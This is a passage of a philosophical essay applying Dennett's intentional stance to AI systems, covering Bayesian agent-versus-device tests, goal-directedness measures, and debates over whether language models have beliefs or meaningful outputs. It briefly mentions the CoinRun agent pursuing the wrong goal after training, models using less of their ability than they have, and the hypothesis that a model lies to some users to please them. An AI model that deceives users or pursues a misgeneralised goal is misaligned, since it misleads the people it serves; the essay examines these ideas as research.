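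Block expected some of his opponents to accept the consequence instead. If they learned that a valued colleague's head was full of tiny people doing the work of a brain, they would say he was as intelligent as ever, since the discovery made no difference to anything he did or would do.

### What prediction leaves out

McCarthy thought Dennett's formula set too low a standard. In his notes on *The Intentional Stance*, he objected that someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and indefinitely and still not know that energy and momentum are conserved. That person would be missing something scientists want to know. The conservation laws apply to every solar system, including ones whose planets nobody has tracked.

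In Dennett's own example, Martians predict a stockbroker's behaviour perfectly, but he still thought they were missing something. This suggests that his considered view requires generalisations as well as correct predictions, although his formula mentions only prediction.

Bennett, who placed himself in Dennett's camp, wanted to make this an explicit rule. He held that people should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this groups cases that a mechanical account would leave separate. A chemist might explain each thing an animal does to get food more precisely than anyone who talks about what it wants, but could not predict, for example, that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

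A thermostat fails Bennett's test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The test accounts for why many people feel it is wrong to credit thermostats with beliefs, without assuming that machines cannot have any. Bennett agreed with Dennett that the difference is a matter of degree, but he thought some things have no beliefs at all.

Dennett often seemed to rely on the same rule. Bennett quotes him as saying that a much too simple mechanical explanation disconfirms an intentional one. Bennett also advised him to stop talking about a "stance", because the word made him sound less of a realist than he was. But the rule does not obviously exclude Block's machine. Knowing that the machine looks up its answers does not tell us what those answers have in common, and the best description is still that they are what a sensible person would say.

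### Agent or mechanism?

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg showed how to calculate which stance to take towards a system. They described a device by a rule that gives its response to each input, and an agent by a goal from which an observer can work out what it will do. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. They illustrated the method with objects moving around a small grid.

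As an example of the comparison, suppose a robot moves around a building with twenty junctions, turning left or right at each. On the agent hypothesis, it is trying to reach one of sixteen rooms, all equally likely at first, and it takes the correct turn for that room 90% of the time. On the device hypothesis, it follows a fixed list of twenty turns, one for each junction, and every possible list is equally likely. An observer watches it once at each junction, and it always takes the turn that leads to the kitchen.

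P(behaviour | device) = (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.00000095

P(behaviour | agent) ≈ (1/16) × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.0076

The second figure ignores the small chance that the robot was heading for another room and made a series of mistakes. The behaviour is about 8,000 times more probable on the agent hypothesis. Even an observer who began by giving that hypothesis a 1% chance should now give it about 99%. As with the black squares, the shorter description is better, and "It wants to get to the kitchen" is much shorter than a list of twenty turns.

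Now suppose that the correct turn for the kitchen is right at every junction. The observer should then also consider a much simpler device that turns the same way 90% of the time, wherever it is. If this device is equally likely to favour left or right, the probability that it behaves as observed is (1/2) × 0.9^20, or about 0.061, which is eight times the probability for the agent. If she compares these two hypotheses and again starts with a 1% probability that the robot is an agent, that probability falls to about 0.1%.

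Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which devices and agents the observer considers and how likely she thinks each one is before she observes the system. Orseau and his colleagues accepted this and therefore called their definition of agency relative. Their definition quantifies Dennett's idea that the observer chooses how to look at a system but doesn't choose how well that view predicts what the system does.

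*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A robot that takes the turn toward the kitchen 90% of the time would score about 0.53 bits per junction. If it took that turn half the time, it would score zero, because assuming that it was trying to reach the kitchen would not improve the observer's predictions.

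In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it is given. They first tested the separate skills a task required, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, then compared the model's result on the whole task with what those skills should have made possible. Most of the models fell short. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference, and each model fell short by a fairly consistent amount from task to task.

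These measures can disagree about the same system. A model that always takes three measurements when it could easily take ten is not using all its abilities, but an observer who knows this habit can predict its behavior very well. The 2025 results describe models that companies have since replaced, so current models may do better. The results are evidence that a model's failure to reach a goal does not necessarily mean that it lacked the skill or the goal.

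### The coffee machine moves upstairs

People who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are predicting what it would do in circumstances that nobody has observed. They might say that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal, where "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. AI safety researchers have objected that this describes how the system has behaved so far, and none of that behaviour involved a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear why the description should keep working in new circumstances.

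The calculation about the robot does not answer this. The observer is almost certain that it is heading for the kitchen, so she expects it to take the kitchen turn at a new junction too. But she has compared only two kinds of explanation, and the robot might instead be following the smell of coffee. As long as the coffee machine stays in the kitchen, this would explain all twenty turns equally well. If somebody moved the machine upstairs, her prediction would be wrong.

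She could call the robot an agent only if its supposed goal also predicts what it does in new buildings. This would bring her definition closer to Dennett's test of projectability, but she would still have to find out whether the robot passes before she could rely on the prediction.

Anyone who relies on a method of prediction needs a reason to think that the pattern will hold. Dennett distinguished knowing how to use a method from knowing why it works, with an imaginary case in which astrology really does predict what some people do. Astrologers could show everyone how to make the predictions and still have no idea why they came true. He thought the short explanation of why the intentional stance works on people was that evolution had designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to.

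Bennett asked what could justify predicting that an animal will seek food in a way nobody has seen it use. Suppose an observer has seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food, and it now smells food it could reach only by digging. Its past behaviour might be a collection of unrelated reflexes, none of which involves digging. Bennett thought two facts could justify predicting that it will dig. It may have inherited its habits because they got food for its ancestors, in which case it is no coincidence that they all lead to food. Or it may be able to learn from experience which movements bring food, and have learned about digging when nobody was watching.

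Training could play a similar part for an AI system, since it keeps whatever earns a reward. But the CoinRun agent still ran past the coin when researchers moved the coin. They had good reason to expect the agent to keep doing something that had worked in training, but they couldn't tell from its training whether that would be going for the coin or running to the end of the level. Smolin and Wilder's predictions carried over from medical cases to a party game, so attributed beliefs sometimes still predict behavior when the subject changes. That change is much smaller than the one from a test to a situation in which the system could do serious damage.

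### What researchers can find inside

An engineer could open up the robot. If she finds a coffee sensor connected to the wheels, she will know the robot will follow the coffee machine upstairs. If she finds a floor plan with the kitchen marked on it, and changing the mark changes where the robot goes, she has good reason to expect it to head for the kitchen whatever happens to the coffee.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody described the board or the rules to the model, but it learned to make legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probes classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

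A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model used the board information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity to represent a different board, and the model began to make moves that were legal on that board.

Goldstein and Levinstein also use the experiment to answer people who think that language models only memorise. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model played just as well from that opening. Another model, trained to do a type of addition, did memorise answers at first, a little like Block's machine. It answered the sums in its training perfectly and new sums poorly. With more training, it developed a general method and then lost the parts that stored memorised answers.

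Dennett would have welcomed such findings without thinking that belief depended on them. He said that one could accept that there is a pattern in what people do and still doubt that there is a matching pattern in their brains. Fodor disagreed. On his view, which Goldstein and Levinstein call representationalism, a belief requires an inner state that represents something and has the right effects on thought and action. Finding a representation of the board inside the Othello model would then be part of showing that the model has beliefs, whereas for Dennett it would help explain why the predictions work.

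### Does ChatGPT pass Dennett's test?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are much less sure that the models have beliefs and desires. On an interpretationist view, a system has these only if goals explain its actions well.

They do not think being confined to text is evidence against a chatbot having beliefs and aims. A person who could act only by typing might still have plans, and some models now control robot arms. Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large job into parts, write code in several files, test it and try something else when the test fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in one of the files and wants the tests to pass.

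But Goldstein and Levinstein also mention several reasons for caution. Coding agents get their goals from users, and many start each session with no memory of the last. A company's training, its instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, with no clear ranking among them. The weakest of these reasons seems to be that users set the goals. An employee told to fix a bug can want to fix it, and an observer can predict what he will do without knowing whose idea it was.

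A philosopher might also object that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, and that a model's weights are fixed once people are using it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the text of a conversation changes what the model represents, so an instance can revise its view within a conversation even if the revision is lost afterwards.

They think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that a language model has beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it may be hard to see its behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, the agent that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another reply is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and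 says different things to different people because it is lying to some of them.

The suggestion about lying is risky for an interpretationist. If she can explain any inconsistency by saying the model did not mean it, she can fit a goal to whatever the model does, as Dennett's lecturer did with his lectern. To avoid this, she would have to predict which users the model will lie to and what it will tell them. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and ask for more research on whether models' plans persist when the prompt changes.

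### What does "bat" mean?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that large language models have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They argue that only her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she thinks she has seen the animal but it is a baseball bat, most people would say she was wrong, even though everyone else in the room could see what was there.

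Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Sita has the intention if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even without a conscious plan. But they argue that a language model has nothing that could play this role. It breaks text into fragments, gives each fragment a number, and learns which numbers tend to follow which. They see no way for the model to register that its numbers stand for words, since the same kind of program can learn from images or brain scans. They think that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next fragment.

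One step in this argument looks weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or sport. Goldstein and Levinstein's account of how these models work suggests that this is true only at the start. The model gives a word the same initial code wherever it appears, then repeatedly adjusts that code based on the words before it. By the end, "bat" has a different code in a passage about flying mammals than in one about baseball. That difference could help cause what the model writes next, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say happens in Sita's case.

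Their other argument is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on English and write the same replies. They conclude that nothing in the model can determine what its words mean.

McCarthy's codebreaker would doubt that this could ever happen, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and it is hard to believe that all of it could make equally good sense as a discussion of something else. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, like Block's, requires only that such a case be possible. Dennett conceded that a rich enough system forces a single interpretation on us only in practice, never in principle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree with him about whether that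 is enough for meaning.

The disagreement makes little difference to prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn things from a chatbot by pretending that a competent speaker produced its replies. If it writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, a reader who takes "bat" to mean the animal learns something true. They compare this to reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. The comparison seems unfair, since a chatbot will usually give a relevant answer to a follow-up question and an ant will not. But they could reply that this only makes the pretence more useful with a chatbot than with an ant.

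### Desires, harm and consciousness

Dennett (1993) was cautious about saying how real beliefs are, describing himself in *Back from the Drawing Board* as "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions about Reality". Others want an answer for a practical purpose, to find out whether an AI system can be harmed.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one important account, harming someone has to do with whether their desires are satisfied. If a language model has desires, it meets at least part of what is required to be harmed. They add that more may be needed, such as full consciousness, and they do not try to show that any model is conscious. They also set aside theories on which representing the world depends on a basic, unexplained kind of conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have such experience.

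Suppose a user cancels a job while a coding agent is still trying to get the last test to pass. An observer may have predicted every step the agent took by assuming that it wanted the test to pass. If she is an interpretationist, she may conclude that it really did want this. But she cannot tell from her predictions whether the cancellation was bad for the agent, because they would have been just as accurate if it felt nothing.
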